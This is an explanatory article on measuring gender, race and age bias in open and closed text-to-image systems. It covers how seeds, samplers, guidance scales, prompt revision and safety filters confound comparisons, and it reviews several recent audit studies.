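# Comparing bias in closed and open text-to-image models: seeds, samplers, guidance and safety filters

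## How a text-to-image system turns a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image system is software that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, but people can use the image generators in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini only through the two companies' apps and programming interfaces. Researchers audit these systems for social bias by sending a prompt that leaves gender, ethnicity and age open, such as "a photo of a lawyer", collecting many pictures, and counting who appears in them.

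The count depends on both what the model learned from its training pictures and the settings chosen for the run. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model with their own settings. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface, and the provider fixes or hides some of the settings. If an auditor finds that an open model draws fewer women than a closed one, the two models may have learned different things, or their settings may differ. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a prompt becomes a picture.

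### Before generation starts

When a customer of a commercial service types "a photo of a lawyer", the service first checks the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document that the company published alongside the model, describes two such checks. A language model first judges the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses any request that violates them. A second model, which can assess both text and images, then monitors everything that reaches the image generator and can block it there. A request for a photo of a lawyer should normally pass both checks.

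The next step is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model runs. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, documents this for one of the company's two interfaces, the Responses API, where a chat model calls the image generator as a tool. In the guide's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised prompt adds two things the user didn't request: that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. These additions are harmless, but if a rewriter turned "a lawyer" into "a woman in a grey suit", it would determine the lawyer's gender before the image model ran, and so change what an auditor counts. OpenAI returns the revised text along with the picture, so an auditor who uses this interface can read it.

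The prompt, revised or not, then goes to a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers the image model can use. In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call the encoder the first entry point for bias. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on internet text and images. If its numbers for "doctor" are close to its numbers for men, the later stages start with a bias toward depicting doctors as men.

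### From noise to picture

Most open image models use diffusion or a close relative of it. Developers spoil pictures with random noise and train a network to undo the damage. During training, a program takes a real picture, x₀, and mixes it with noise, ε. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard equation for the mixture at stage t:

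xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule as t grows, and each value in ε comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. When ᾱₜ is 0.81, the picture has a weight of 0.9 and the noise a weight of about 0.44, and a person could probably still make out the lawyer. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and about 0.995, and the mixture is almost entirely noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it can predict ε well from the mixture, the stage and the encoded caption.

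Generation runs the other way and begins with pure noise, with no picture underneath. The seed, the number that starts the computer's random generator, fixes this initial noise. The network then predicts the noise in the mixture. If ε̂ is that prediction, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Early estimates are blurry because many pictures are compatible with nearly pure noise. The system therefore moves only part of the way toward x̂₀, to a slightly less noisy mixture, then runs the network again and repeats the process, typically some tens of times. The sampler is the algorithm that determines how far each step goes and whether to add fresh noise. If it adds none, the same weights, prompt, settings and seed give the same picture every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

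The guidance scale, w, adjusts the noise prediction ε̂. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and w sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between them. Setting w = 1 adds no guidance. Rahman and colleagues note that a higher w makes the picture match the prompt more closely but can reduce variety and alter the demographic mix.

The seed, the sampler and the guidance scale do not change the model's trained weights, but they can change who appears in its pictures. When the prompt asks for a lawyer, the seed can determine whether the picture shows a man or a woman, and the sampler and guidance scale can change how often each appears across many seeds. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about bias from a single picture.

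Some newer open models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Smith and colleagues treat the two methods as structurally identical when considering sources of bias, because both place a generating network between a text encoder and a decoder.

Systems such as Stable Diffusion do all of this on a compressed version of the picture, so the decoder has to expand the final result, x₀, into pixels. Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression adds its own bias. It works best on features that are common in the training data, so it may discard fine detail such as particular skin tones, which no decoder could restore. This is an inference from how compression works, and an auditor who counts only men and women would probably not notice the effect.

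### After the picture exists

OpenAI's monitor also checks finished pictures and withholds any classified as breaking policy. The programmers' guide calls both input and output blocks moderation errors, and the error message can include the stage. Output blocks complicate an audit more than input blocks, because the model has already drawn a person who is then left out of the count. If a safety filter withholds pictures of women more often than pictures of men, the share of women among the delivered pictures falls even though the model has not changed.

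In the last step, delivery, OpenAI attaches metadata about the picture's origin and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's documentation for its image models, states that all their pictures contain the same watermark. Neither the metadata nor the watermark should affect who appears in the picture.

### Services that may have no sampler

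An autoregressive image model treats a picture as a sequence of tokens, small coded pieces, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of word fragments. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, and repeats this until the sequence is complete. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. Each draw introduces randomness, whereas a diffusion model starts from random noise. The random generator that makes the draws can still take a seed, and developers can build in a form of guidance, but there are no denoising steps and therefore no diffusion sampler to match. Hybrids are also possible, for instance a token model whose output a diffusion model then renders.

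It is hard to find out which kind a closed service uses. In the system card for GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) said that the new generator was autoregressive, whereas its older DALL·E line was a diffusion model. But the company later declined to specify whether Images 2.0 was a diffusion model, an autoregressive one or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The system card for Images 2.5 does not describe the model's architecture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the newest models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst, on 4 November.

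Two details in the programmers' guide would suit a token-based model. OpenAI bills image output at $30 per million tokens, so a picture of 824 tokens costs about two and a half cents. There is also a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it renders and defaults to high. The pricing is weak evidence, though, because a company could also bill for a diffusion model in tokens.

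Google's documents suggest the same thing and are about as inconclusive. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* gives the size of the image output in tokens and, for the architecture, refers readers to Gemini 3 Flash, the general-purpose model on which the image model is built. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) does the same, with Gemini 3 Pro as the base. Google now recommends a later model, Nano Banana 2.1, for new projects. Its older Imagen models used diffusion, but Firebase, Google's app-development platform, warned developers in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that these models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026.

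An auditor comparing Stable Diffusion with one of these services therefore can't assume that the service has a sampler or a step count. OpenAI's older diffusion models had both, even if auditors didn't know which values the company had chosen, but its current models may have neither.

### Who controls which link

In a third arrangement, between running an open model on the auditor's own machine and using a closed service, a company runs the downloadable weights on its own computers and sells access. The auditor knows which model is named and can often set the seed, the number of steps and the guidance scale, but has to trust the host about the rest. For example, the host may have added a safety filter or may serve a distilled model, a faster version trained to imitate the original in fewer steps. The table gives the usual position for each link, but individual hosts and providers vary.

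| Link in the chain | Open model run locally | Open model hosted by a company | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | Auditor controls; none by default in most set-ups | Host controls | Provider controls, sometimes with a choice of strictness |
| Prompt revision | None unless the auditor adds it | Host controls; often none | Provider controls; may show the revised text |
| Text encoding | Auditor can inspect and replace the encoder | Host runs it, supposedly unaltered | Hidden |
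| Initial noise (seed) | Auditor controls | Auditor controls if the host accepts a seed | Usually hidden |
| Denoising (sampler, steps, guidance scale) | Auditor controls | Auditor controls what the host exposes | Fixed or hidden; may not exist |
| Decoding | Auditor can inspect and replace the decoder | Host runs it | Hidden |
| Image check | Auditor can switch it off | Host controls | Provider controls |
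| Delivery | Auditor saves the picture as generated | Host controls | Provider controls; may add a watermark and metadata |

Even in the first column, the auditor does not control everything. The auditor has to take the weights as the developer trained them, and an auditor who can choose how strict a filter is may still be unable to turn it off. OpenAI's guide lists two moderation values for its image models, "auto" and a less restrictive "low", and states that the company filters all prompts and generated images.

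### Measuring bias

Smith and colleagues distinguish bias, a measured skew in who appears in the images, from fairness, which can't be judged without a view about who ought to appear. The measures below describe only bias in this sense.

The group share is the fraction of generated people whom a classifier or human annotator assigns to a group. If each picture scores 1 when it shows a woman and 0 otherwise, the share of women, p, is the average score over all N pictures. For example, if 30 of system A's 100 pictures of lawyers show women, and 60 of system B's 100 do, the shares are 0.30 and 0.60.

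The second measure is the deviation from a reference share r, or |p − r|. Some auditors set r at one half, on the principle that groups should appear equally often, while others use a census or workforce figure. The choice can change which system looks worse, even for the same pictures. Against a reference of 0.50, system A deviates by 0.20 and system B by 0.10, so A looks worse. Against 0.40, the deviations swap and B looks worse. The deviation also doesn't show whether a group is over- or underrepresented, so an auditor should always report the group shares alongside it.

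Using the share in the training data as the reference would show whether a model copies a skew or amplifies it, but outsiders cannot see a closed service's training data. Even for Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) chose not to estimate this share for lawyers in *How I Met Your Bias*. The training captions are long and detailed, while audit prompts are short and neutral, so a simple count of lawyers would not be a like-for-like baseline.

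With more than two groups, total variation distance is convenient. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and reference shares, ½ Σ |p_g − r_g|, where g runs over the groups. Suppose 60% of system A's lawyers are under 35, 35% are 35 to 54 and 5% are older, while the reference shares are 30%, 45% and 25%. The differences are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, so the distance is half of 0.60, or 0.30. This means 30% of the pictures would have to change age group to match the reference. With only two groups, the measure equals the simple deviation. An auditor can also use system B's shares in place of the reference to compare the two systems without deciding what the right mix would be.

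Labelling errors, whether made by people or by a model, affect all these numbers. Roos and colleagues used a face detector to discard pictures without exactly one clearly visible face, then had a vision-language model, LLaVA, answer yes or no to whether the person was male. This method measures perceived gender, and it makes mistakes. Suppose 20% of a system's lawyers look like women to careful human annotators, and the classifier mislabels one woman in ten and one man in twenty. The measured share of women will be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. If a second system has the same true share but a more painterly style, and the classifier mislabels one man in ten instead of one in twenty, the measured share will be 26%. The four-point gap comes entirely from labelling errors. An auditor needs to check a sample from each system by hand and report how many pictures the face detector removed.

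### Confounders

In comparisons of this kind, a confounder is a setting that differs between two systems and also changes the group share. The watermark is not a confounder because, although it differs between a local copy of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, it does not change who appears. The guidance scale does change who appears, but it cannot explain a gap between two runs in which it had the same effect.

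Roos and colleagues give an example of the second condition. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps, so the share of women ranged from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. Each figure is based on at least 673 portraits, and most on several thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If two auditors tested these same weights at the two extremes without reporting their step counts, a reader could easily conclude that they had tested two different models, one nearly four times as likely as the other to produce a woman.

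## Deciding whether to compare models or services

If those two auditors each wanted to know what visitors to a particular website would get, and the two websites ran the same weights with different step counts, then both measured the right thing. They would be wrong only if they presented the gap as a difference between two sets of weights. An auditor therefore has to decide what to compare before choosing any settings, and there are three sensible options.

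A default comparison measures what people get when they type a prompt without changing any settings. It treats prompt revision, the safety filter and the guidance scale as parts of the product. A school district choosing a picture tool for its pupils needs this comparison, as does a journalist or regulator, because most users probably never change a setting.

In a matched comparison, the auditor gives both systems the same settings to measure what their trained weights produce. Researchers need this comparison to test whether a new set of training images reduced a skew. Developers also need it when choosing which weights to train further, since they will replace the original settings.

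The setting range is the difference between the highest and lowest share of a group in one model's images as the auditor varies a setting. When Roos and colleagues generated images of lawyers, the range was 3.8 percentage points across the step counts they tried. A company that plans to build an app on an open model needs this figure, because it will choose the settings itself and may later cut the number of steps to save money.

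Anyone with an account can run a default comparison on a closed service. Outsiders can't run a matched one, because they can't copy settings the provider hides or that may not exist. They can measure the setting range only for the controls the provider exposes. Replicate, which sells access to hosted image models, lists three inputs for Google's Imagen 4: the prompt, the aspect ratio and the strictness of the safety filter. An auditor could measure how much the filter setting changes the share of women in images of lawyers, but not how much the guidance scale would. If the share barely changes, that may be because the service has few controls.

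### What a gap at default settings contains

A little algebra shows why a default comparison can't stand in for a matched one. Let P_A(s) be the share of women that system A produces at settings s, where the settings include any prompt revision and any safety filter. Let d_A be A's default settings, and let m be one set of settings that the auditor gives to both systems. The gap at defaults then splits exactly into three parts:

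P_A(d_A) − P_B(d_B) = [P_A(d_A) − P_A(m)] + [P_A(m) − P_B(m)] + [P_B(m) − P_B(d_B)]

The middle bracket is the matched gap, and the outer brackets are the effects of each system's own defaults. In the invented example from earlier, women appear in 30% of A's pictures of lawyers and 60% of B's. If both systems are open models and the shares at matched settings are 38% and 50%, the gap of −0.30 is −0.08 − 0.12 − 0.10. The weights account for 12 of the 30 percentage points and the defaults for the other 18.

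Now suppose B is a closed service, so P_B(m) is unknown. The auditor can still measure the −0.08 and knows that the other two brackets add up to −0.22, but any split between them fits the data. B's weights might produce women as often as A's do, with prompt revision adding all 22 points. Conversely, two services with the same share of women at their default settings may have very different weights, if one provider corrects a skew that the other never had.

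Even between open models, the matched gap depends on m. The share of men in a model's images changes with the step count, so an auditor can't call any single share the true bias of its weights. A matched result means little unless the auditor states the settings with it.

### Two closed services at their defaults

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) compares two closed services, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestrio sent each prompt to each service 400 times, producing 3,200 images. The study used the versions available through Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure on 28 January 2026. Balestrio set the resolution to 1024 by 1024 pixels, left every other parameter at its default and fixed no seeds. DeepFace, a software library for analysing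 faces, labelled each person's apparent gender, race and age.

The software labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, compared with 29.4% of those in GPT's. The result for each prompt is more informative than the average.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% | 85.7 |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% | 62.8 |
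| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% | 81.8 |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% | 27.0 |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% | 64.3 |

The direction of the gap is the same in every row, but its size more than triples between "someone" and "a human being". These prompts all look equally neutral, yet an auditor who used only one could have reported a gap of 27 points or 86, depending on the prompt. The two services hardly differed on race. The software labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white.

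Chance can't explain the gender gap. With 1,600 images per service, the sampling error on a 64-point gap is only two or three points either way. Labelling errors are also an unlikely explanation. If the software mislabelled the same fraction of women and men in both sets of pictures, the errors would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Balestrio goes further and argues that equal conditions make the differences "attributable to model behavior rather than experimental artifacts". The argument is that both services received the same prompts, the same resolution and no other instructions, so any remaining differences must come from the models. This is right if "model" means the whole service as it stood in January 2026. It doesn't hold for the weights, because Google and OpenAI each chose what happens to a prompt before it reaches the image generator and which finished pictures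 to withhold, and Balestrio had no way to equalise those choices.

The results for the word "someone" show why the distinction matters. Balestrio attributes the jump to 72.5% women to associations that GPT Image 1.5 learned in training. That may well be the cause, but a language model that expanded "someone" into a longer description of a woman would produce the same counts. OpenAI documents prompt revision for one of its interfaces. Balestrio doesn't report which kind of interface the Azure requests used or include any revised prompts, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

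Balestrio's tentative account of the Gemini result has the same difficulty. Balestrio suggests that a deliberate attempt to counteract male-heavy training data may have overshot and produced the female majority. Google could have made this correction in the model's weights, through training, or outside them, through instructions to a language model that revises prompts. The difference matters to a researcher studying how training pictures create bias, but not to someone who only wants to know what Gemini's users got in January.

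### A closed service and two open models in one ranking

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ranks a closed service, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, alongside two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The method borrows from US anti-discrimination law, where courts accept occupations, neighbourhoods and surnames as indirect evidence about race. Each of the 150 prompts specifies a person's occupation, place of origin or surname, with 50 prompts of each type. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each system and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that can read images, to assign each person to a racial category.

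They then computed the total variation distance between each prompt's pictures and US census figures. This distance is the share of pictures that would have to change category to match the census.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
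| All 150 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are effectively tied. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.309 to 0.320 and 0.311 to 0.322, overlap almost completely, and which is closer to the census depends on the kind of prompt. Stable Diffusion comes last for all three kinds of prompt, by a margin far larger than the sampling error.

Labelling is a bigger worry here than in Balestrio's study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.786 and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. Agreement was much worse for the Hispanic category, at 0.463. Still, labelling errors could create a gap of 0.14 only if they moved a net 14% or so of the images into the wrong categories, and did so differently for different systems. Most of the disagreements over Hispanic faces were about whether the person was white, whereas Stable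 Diffusion's pictures differ from the others' in having too few white people and many Asian people. So I would guess that Stable Diffusion does rank last, though the exact size of the gap may be wrong.

It is much less clear what the ranking shows about the models' weights. In their main text, Mucher and colleagues give no guidance scale, step count, seed policy, filter setting or prompt-revision setting for any of the three systems. A reader therefore can't tell whether the two open models ran with comparable settings, and for Imagen 4 Fast some of these values may be impossible to find out. In the researchers' runs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo gave a racial mix further from the US census than the other two systems did, but this doesn't show that its developer, Stability AI, trained a more biased model than Google did.

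Mucher and colleagues don't make that second claim. They say their experiments test the auditing method and don't fully assess the generators, and that they chose fast, cheap versions partly because of cost. The slower Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could rank differently.

The distances also hide a good deal. Imagen 4 Fast ties for first place, yet it had the lowest count of the three for pictures that Gemini labelled as showing a Black person, only 172 out of about 15,000. Last place depends on using an American reference. The researchers point out that Stable Diffusion's mix looks more like the world population, in which Asian people make up a far larger share.

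Mucher and colleagues open their paper with a third grader who asks her school's approved AI platform for a picture of a lawyer and repeatedly gets white men. To find out what that child would see, an auditor would have to test the platform itself, including anything its operator adds to the prompt. Testing the underlying model through another company's interface could produce different results.

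The choice of host matters for the same reason. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, a public web tool, generates 15,000 images with any model available on Replicate and compares them with US demographic data. Replicate fills in a default for every input the caller leaves blank. Its default filter level for Imagen 4 is the most permissive of three but still blocks some prompts. Another host could pick a stricter default for the same model, so "Imagen 4 at default settings" is incomplete unless the auditor also names the host.

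Earlier audits differ in size as well as in settings. Mucher and colleagues tabulate nine of them, with 6 to 10,000 images per prompt and a median of 50. The audit with 6 images per prompt used 1,016 prompts, while the one with 10,000 used 40. With six images, the share of women for a single prompt can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points, so such an audit gives some information about occupations on average but very little about any one occupation, such as lawyers.

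### Open models at recommended settings

An auditor who tests only open models can control nearly everything, but the comparison may still not be matched. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five open models: Flux, Flux Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt with each model. They then removed images that showed no clearly gendered person or showed both men and women, which left about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million images. All five models produced more men than women overall, and the occupation prompts gave the most lopsided results.

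The researchers used each developer's recommended guidance scale and number of steps. Flux Schnell, a distilled model, ran for 4 steps and the others for 50. The guidance scale was 3.5 for Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.0 for Flux Schnell. This default comparison among open models shows what someone who follows the developers' instructions would get.

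Girrbach and colleagues observe that larger models are not noticeably less biased than smaller ones, and infer that increasing a model's capacity won't solve the problem. But they ran the larger and smaller Stable Diffusion models at different guidance scales. If guidance affects the share of women in the images, this difference could hide an effect of size or create a false one. The inference may be correct, but testing it would require running Large and Medium at the same guidance scale, which anyone with the weights can do.

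The researchers also made two changes that were not part of the developers' recommended guidance and steps. They generated the Flux images at 512 by 512 pixels to save computing time, but used 1024 by 1024 for the other four models. And they put "a high-quality picture of" before every prompt for the Stable Diffusion models only, because they found that it improved the pictures. Either change could affect who appears in the pictures.

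Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the results. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate portraits of hospital staff. With FLUX.1-dev, 5% of the surgeons were men when the prompt included the word "beautiful", compared with 67% when it included "corporate". "High-quality" is probably a milder word than either, but it could still have an effect.

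Girrbach and colleagues tested five openings for each prompt, including "a person", "an individual" and "someone", and found only slight and roughly balanced shifts in gender. In GPT Image 1.5, Balestrio found a difference of 64 points between "an individual" and "someone". This contrast is weak evidence that something other than ordinary word associations affected the OpenAI service's results. The evidence is weak because Girrbach and colleagues' prompts also named an activity, a place, an object or a job, which leaves the opening words less influence over the image.

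Vandewiele and colleagues chose open models because, they argue, closed services hide their prompt revision and configuration and can change both without users noticing. They ran everything on their own machines, aiming for results that "directly reflect the intrinsic behavior of the models". This eliminated hidden prompt revision, an advantage over Balestrio's design. They also gave all six models identical prompts and published the sampler, step count and guidance scale for each.

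However, those published values differ from model to model. The guidance scale ranges from 1.0 to 8.0, five models ran for 20 steps and one for 28, and one model used a different sampler from the rest. "Intrinsic behavior" is therefore too strong a description here as well, but the error is much easier to fix because another team can change any of these values and rerun the weights.

The two teams have two models in common, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev (which Girrbach and colleagues call simply Flux). Girrbach and colleagues ran both for 50 steps, while Vandewiele and colleagues ran both for 20. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the guidance scale also differed, at 3.5 against 4.0. If the teams' figures for surgeons differed, the weights would be among the least likely causes.

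Using identical settings also has limits. A distilled model trained to work in four steps, often with guidance built in, isn't meant to run for 50 steps at a guidance scale of 7, and an ordinary model would produce poor pictures in four steps. Giving both the same settings could mean comparing a model that works as intended with one that barely works. Matched comparisons are therefore most convincing between closely related models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Medium. For models that differ more, an auditor would do better to report each model's setting range over the values at which it works properly.

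### The argument over default settings

Most comparisons that include closed services use default settings. For example, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) audited 27 open and closed systems using 51,300 images. It ran the open models with fixed seeds and default settings, some on the researchers' own machines and some through hosts, and queried the closed services with the providers' default settings.

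The main reason to compare systems at their default settings is that those are the settings people encounter. If a teacher asks two services for a picture of "a person" and one nearly always returns a woman, it makes no difference to the teacher whether the cause is the weights or a hidden instruction. A matched comparison can easily use settings that nobody uses outside the audit. Using defaults also gives auditors the same rule for open and closed systems, which leaves less room to pick settings that make a favoured system look good.

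Defaults vary with how people access a model. Balestrio defends using default parameters as typical user behaviour, which is probably true of programmers who call these services from their own software. But a prompt typed into the ChatGPT or Gemini app goes through a chat model first, and the resulting images may show a different mix of people. A comparison of defaults should access the models the same way its intended readers do.

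The first argument against comparing services at their default settings is that vendors choose those settings. A provider could add a single instruction to its prompt reviser ("vary the gender of people in short prompts"), and its audit results would improve without any change to the model's weights. This would help users who type short prompts. But auditors also mostly use short prompts, so they could easily miss that the balance disappears with longer descriptions.

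Vendors can also change their choices at any time. Balestrio limits the findings to the versions and endpoints available during the study, and OpenAI has since released several newer image models. Google had warned that the Imagen models could shut down from August 2026, so readers of Mucher and colleagues' November paper may be unable to repeat the Imagen part. They can still download and rerun Flux Schnell.

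For open models, it isn't clear what the default settings are. The weights don't specify the number of sampling steps, for example. The developer recommends one value, the software that runs the model may start with another, and a hosting service may have chosen a third to reduce its costs. An auditor who reports using "default settings" for an open model has to say whose defaults they used.

Default settings are still acceptable when a comparison includes a closed service, because there is no alternative, but the conclusion then applies only to the services as delivered, on a stated date and through a stated access route. When every system is open, there is much less excuse for testing only the defaults, since a second run at matched settings takes only computing time.

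The best available additional test for comparing an open model with a closed service is to vary the open model's settings and see whether its group share ever reaches the service's. Suppose women make up 25% to 45% of the lawyers generated by open model A across all reasonable combinations of settings, and 60% of those generated by closed service B. The auditor can then rule out A's settings as the explanation for the gap, but can't tell whether the cause is A's weights, B's weights or something B's provider adds.

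## Listing the settings each system exposes and hides

Before varying a closed service's settings, an auditor has to find out which ones exist. The best place to look is the provider's developer documentation, which lists the fields a request can contain and often their default values. The table covers five ways of reaching closed image models, as the providers documented them in late 2026. A dash means the documents discussed below list no such control.

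| Setting | OpenAI, direct | OpenAI, through a chat model | Google Imagen 4 on Vertex AI | Google Gemini 3.x image models | xAI, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | — | — | Can set, with conditions | — | — |
| Guidance scale | — | — | Field exists; no default stated | — | — |
| Steps and sampler | — | — | — | — | — |
| Prompt revision | No documented switch | Automatic; caller picks the chat model | On by default; can turn off | — | No documented switch |
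| Revised prompt | Not returned | Returned | Returned if the original is under 30 words | — | Not returned since about March 2026 |
| Filter strictness | "auto" (default) or "low" | "auto" (default) or "low" | Three levels; default is the middle one | Can set | — |
| Limits on people | — | — | All ages (default), adults only, or nobody | No setting; people allowed | — |
| Model version | Dated names for some models | Can choose the image model; reply omits its name | Numbered, not dated | Numbered, not dated | Numbered, not dated |

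*Create image*, OpenAI's reference page for the direct route, has no field for a seed, guidance scale, step count or sampler, the settings that define a run of an open diffusion model. Callers can choose the picture's size, rendering quality and complexity (how much the model plans before rendering). Quality defaults to "auto", which leaves the choice to OpenAI, so an auditor should send a fixed value.

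The complexity setting also needs a fixed value. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* shows one prompt, for a football team celebrating in a stadium, at all three levels. The trophy has a crown at low complexity and a laurel wreath at medium. This difference could be due to chance, since there is only one picture per level and no seed to hold constant. But OpenAI says complexity matters most when a prompt leaves design decisions open, and "a photo of a lawyer" leaves almost all of them open, including who the lawyer is.

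It's unclear whether OpenAI revises prompts on the direct route. The sample response on the reference page includes a "revised_prompt" field, but according to OpenAI's *Images*, a companion page, GPT image models don't return it. The reference page also says that a "prompt_rewriter" doesn't work with one of the output formats, but it never defines the term. The absence of a revised prompt in a response therefore doesn't prove that the original prompt reached the image model unchanged.

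On the other route, where OpenAI returns the revised text, the caller can't turn revision off but can choose the chat model that writes it. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) used a small chat model, gpt-5.4-nano, to revise prompts for GPT Image 1.5. A larger chat model could revise the same prompts differently, so an audit should report both the chat model and the image model. The chat model can also edit an earlier picture in the conversation instead of making a new one. To prevent this, an auditor can start a new conversation for each prompt and set the "action" field to "generate".

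Imagen exposes more than OpenAI does. Its filter has three levels, with the middle one as the default. When it blocks something, it gives a reason by default, and on request it returns rounded scores for categories such as violence and religion. OpenAI gives only the stage of the block and broad category labels. Imagen may return fewer pictures than the caller requested because the filter can withhold some, so an auditor has to count pictures rather than requests.

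Imagen's setting for generating people could distort an audit of age. Google's *Generate deterministic images* lists the default as "allow_all", which includes minors, for the Imagen 4 generation models and "allow_adult" for most older Imagen models. If an auditor compared Imagen 4 with one of those older models at default settings and found more young people in Imagen 4's pictures, the cause might be this setting rather than the model's weights.

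Google has been replacing Imagen with the Gemini image models, which offer less control over these settings. According to Firebase's migration guide, callers can no longer turn off the watermark, restrict who appears or ask for several pictures in one request. They can adjust the safety settings and a "thinking level". Firebase recommends Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as the replacement for both Imagen 4 Fast (with minimal thinking) and the standard Imagen 4 (with high thinking). An auditor who reports only the model's name would leave out the thinking level.

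xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, offers little beyond the format of the picture. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated on 17 November 2026, lists the number of images, aspect ratio, resolution and response format, and there is also a quality setting. APIYI, a reseller of xAI's model, warns that the model accepts a seed without an error but ignores it. An auditor who sent seed 42 with every request and saw no error could easily report the seed as fixed. The way to check is to send the same request twice and compare the pictures.

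### Open models and Midjourney

Researchers often run open models with Diffusers, a free Python library from Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs, which develops Flux, and Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, also sell access to models on their own servers. Midjourney is a closed service that people mostly use through its website or the chat app Discord. The next table lists the settings as of 2025, and an auditor should check them again before a run.

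| Setting | Diffusers | Black Forest Labs, FLUX1.1 [pro] | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Midjourney, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Can set; random if omitted | Can set | Can set; random if omitted | Can set |
| Guidance scale | Can set; 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev | Hidden | Can set; default 4 | Hidden |
| Steps | Can set; 28 for both models | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
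| Sampler | Can set; default comes with the model | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Prompt revision | None | Off by default | No setting | No setting |
| Filter strictness | No filter for these two models | 0 (strictest) to 6; default 2 | Fixed | Fixed |

The default guidance scale for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large depends on the source. The developer recommended 3.5, which Girrbach and colleagues used. Diffusers defaults to 7.0 for the same weights, and Stability AI's hosted service defaults to 4.

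In Diffusers, the same seed produces different noise depending on whether the random generator runs on the CPU or the GPU. PyTorch, the software Diffusers runs on, doesn't guarantee identical results across versions or machines. To let others reproduce a run, an auditor should record the seed, the device, the versions of both libraries and the exact revision of the model's files.

The table leaves out Midjourney's personalisation setting. Version 7 had it on by default, so the service adjusted pictures to a user's taste once that user had rated enough images. Two auditors with different accounts could therefore have sent the same prompt and drawn from different distributions. An auditor would need to turn personalisation off or treat the account as one of the settings.

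### Settings that depend on other settings

Among the closed services in the first table, only Imagen has a written promise of repeatable output. Google states that the same seed always gives the same images, but only if the caller turns off the invisible watermark.

Google's guide to seeds gives the default for the watermark setting as true (on), while its list of request fields gives it as false. An auditor should therefore send the value explicitly.

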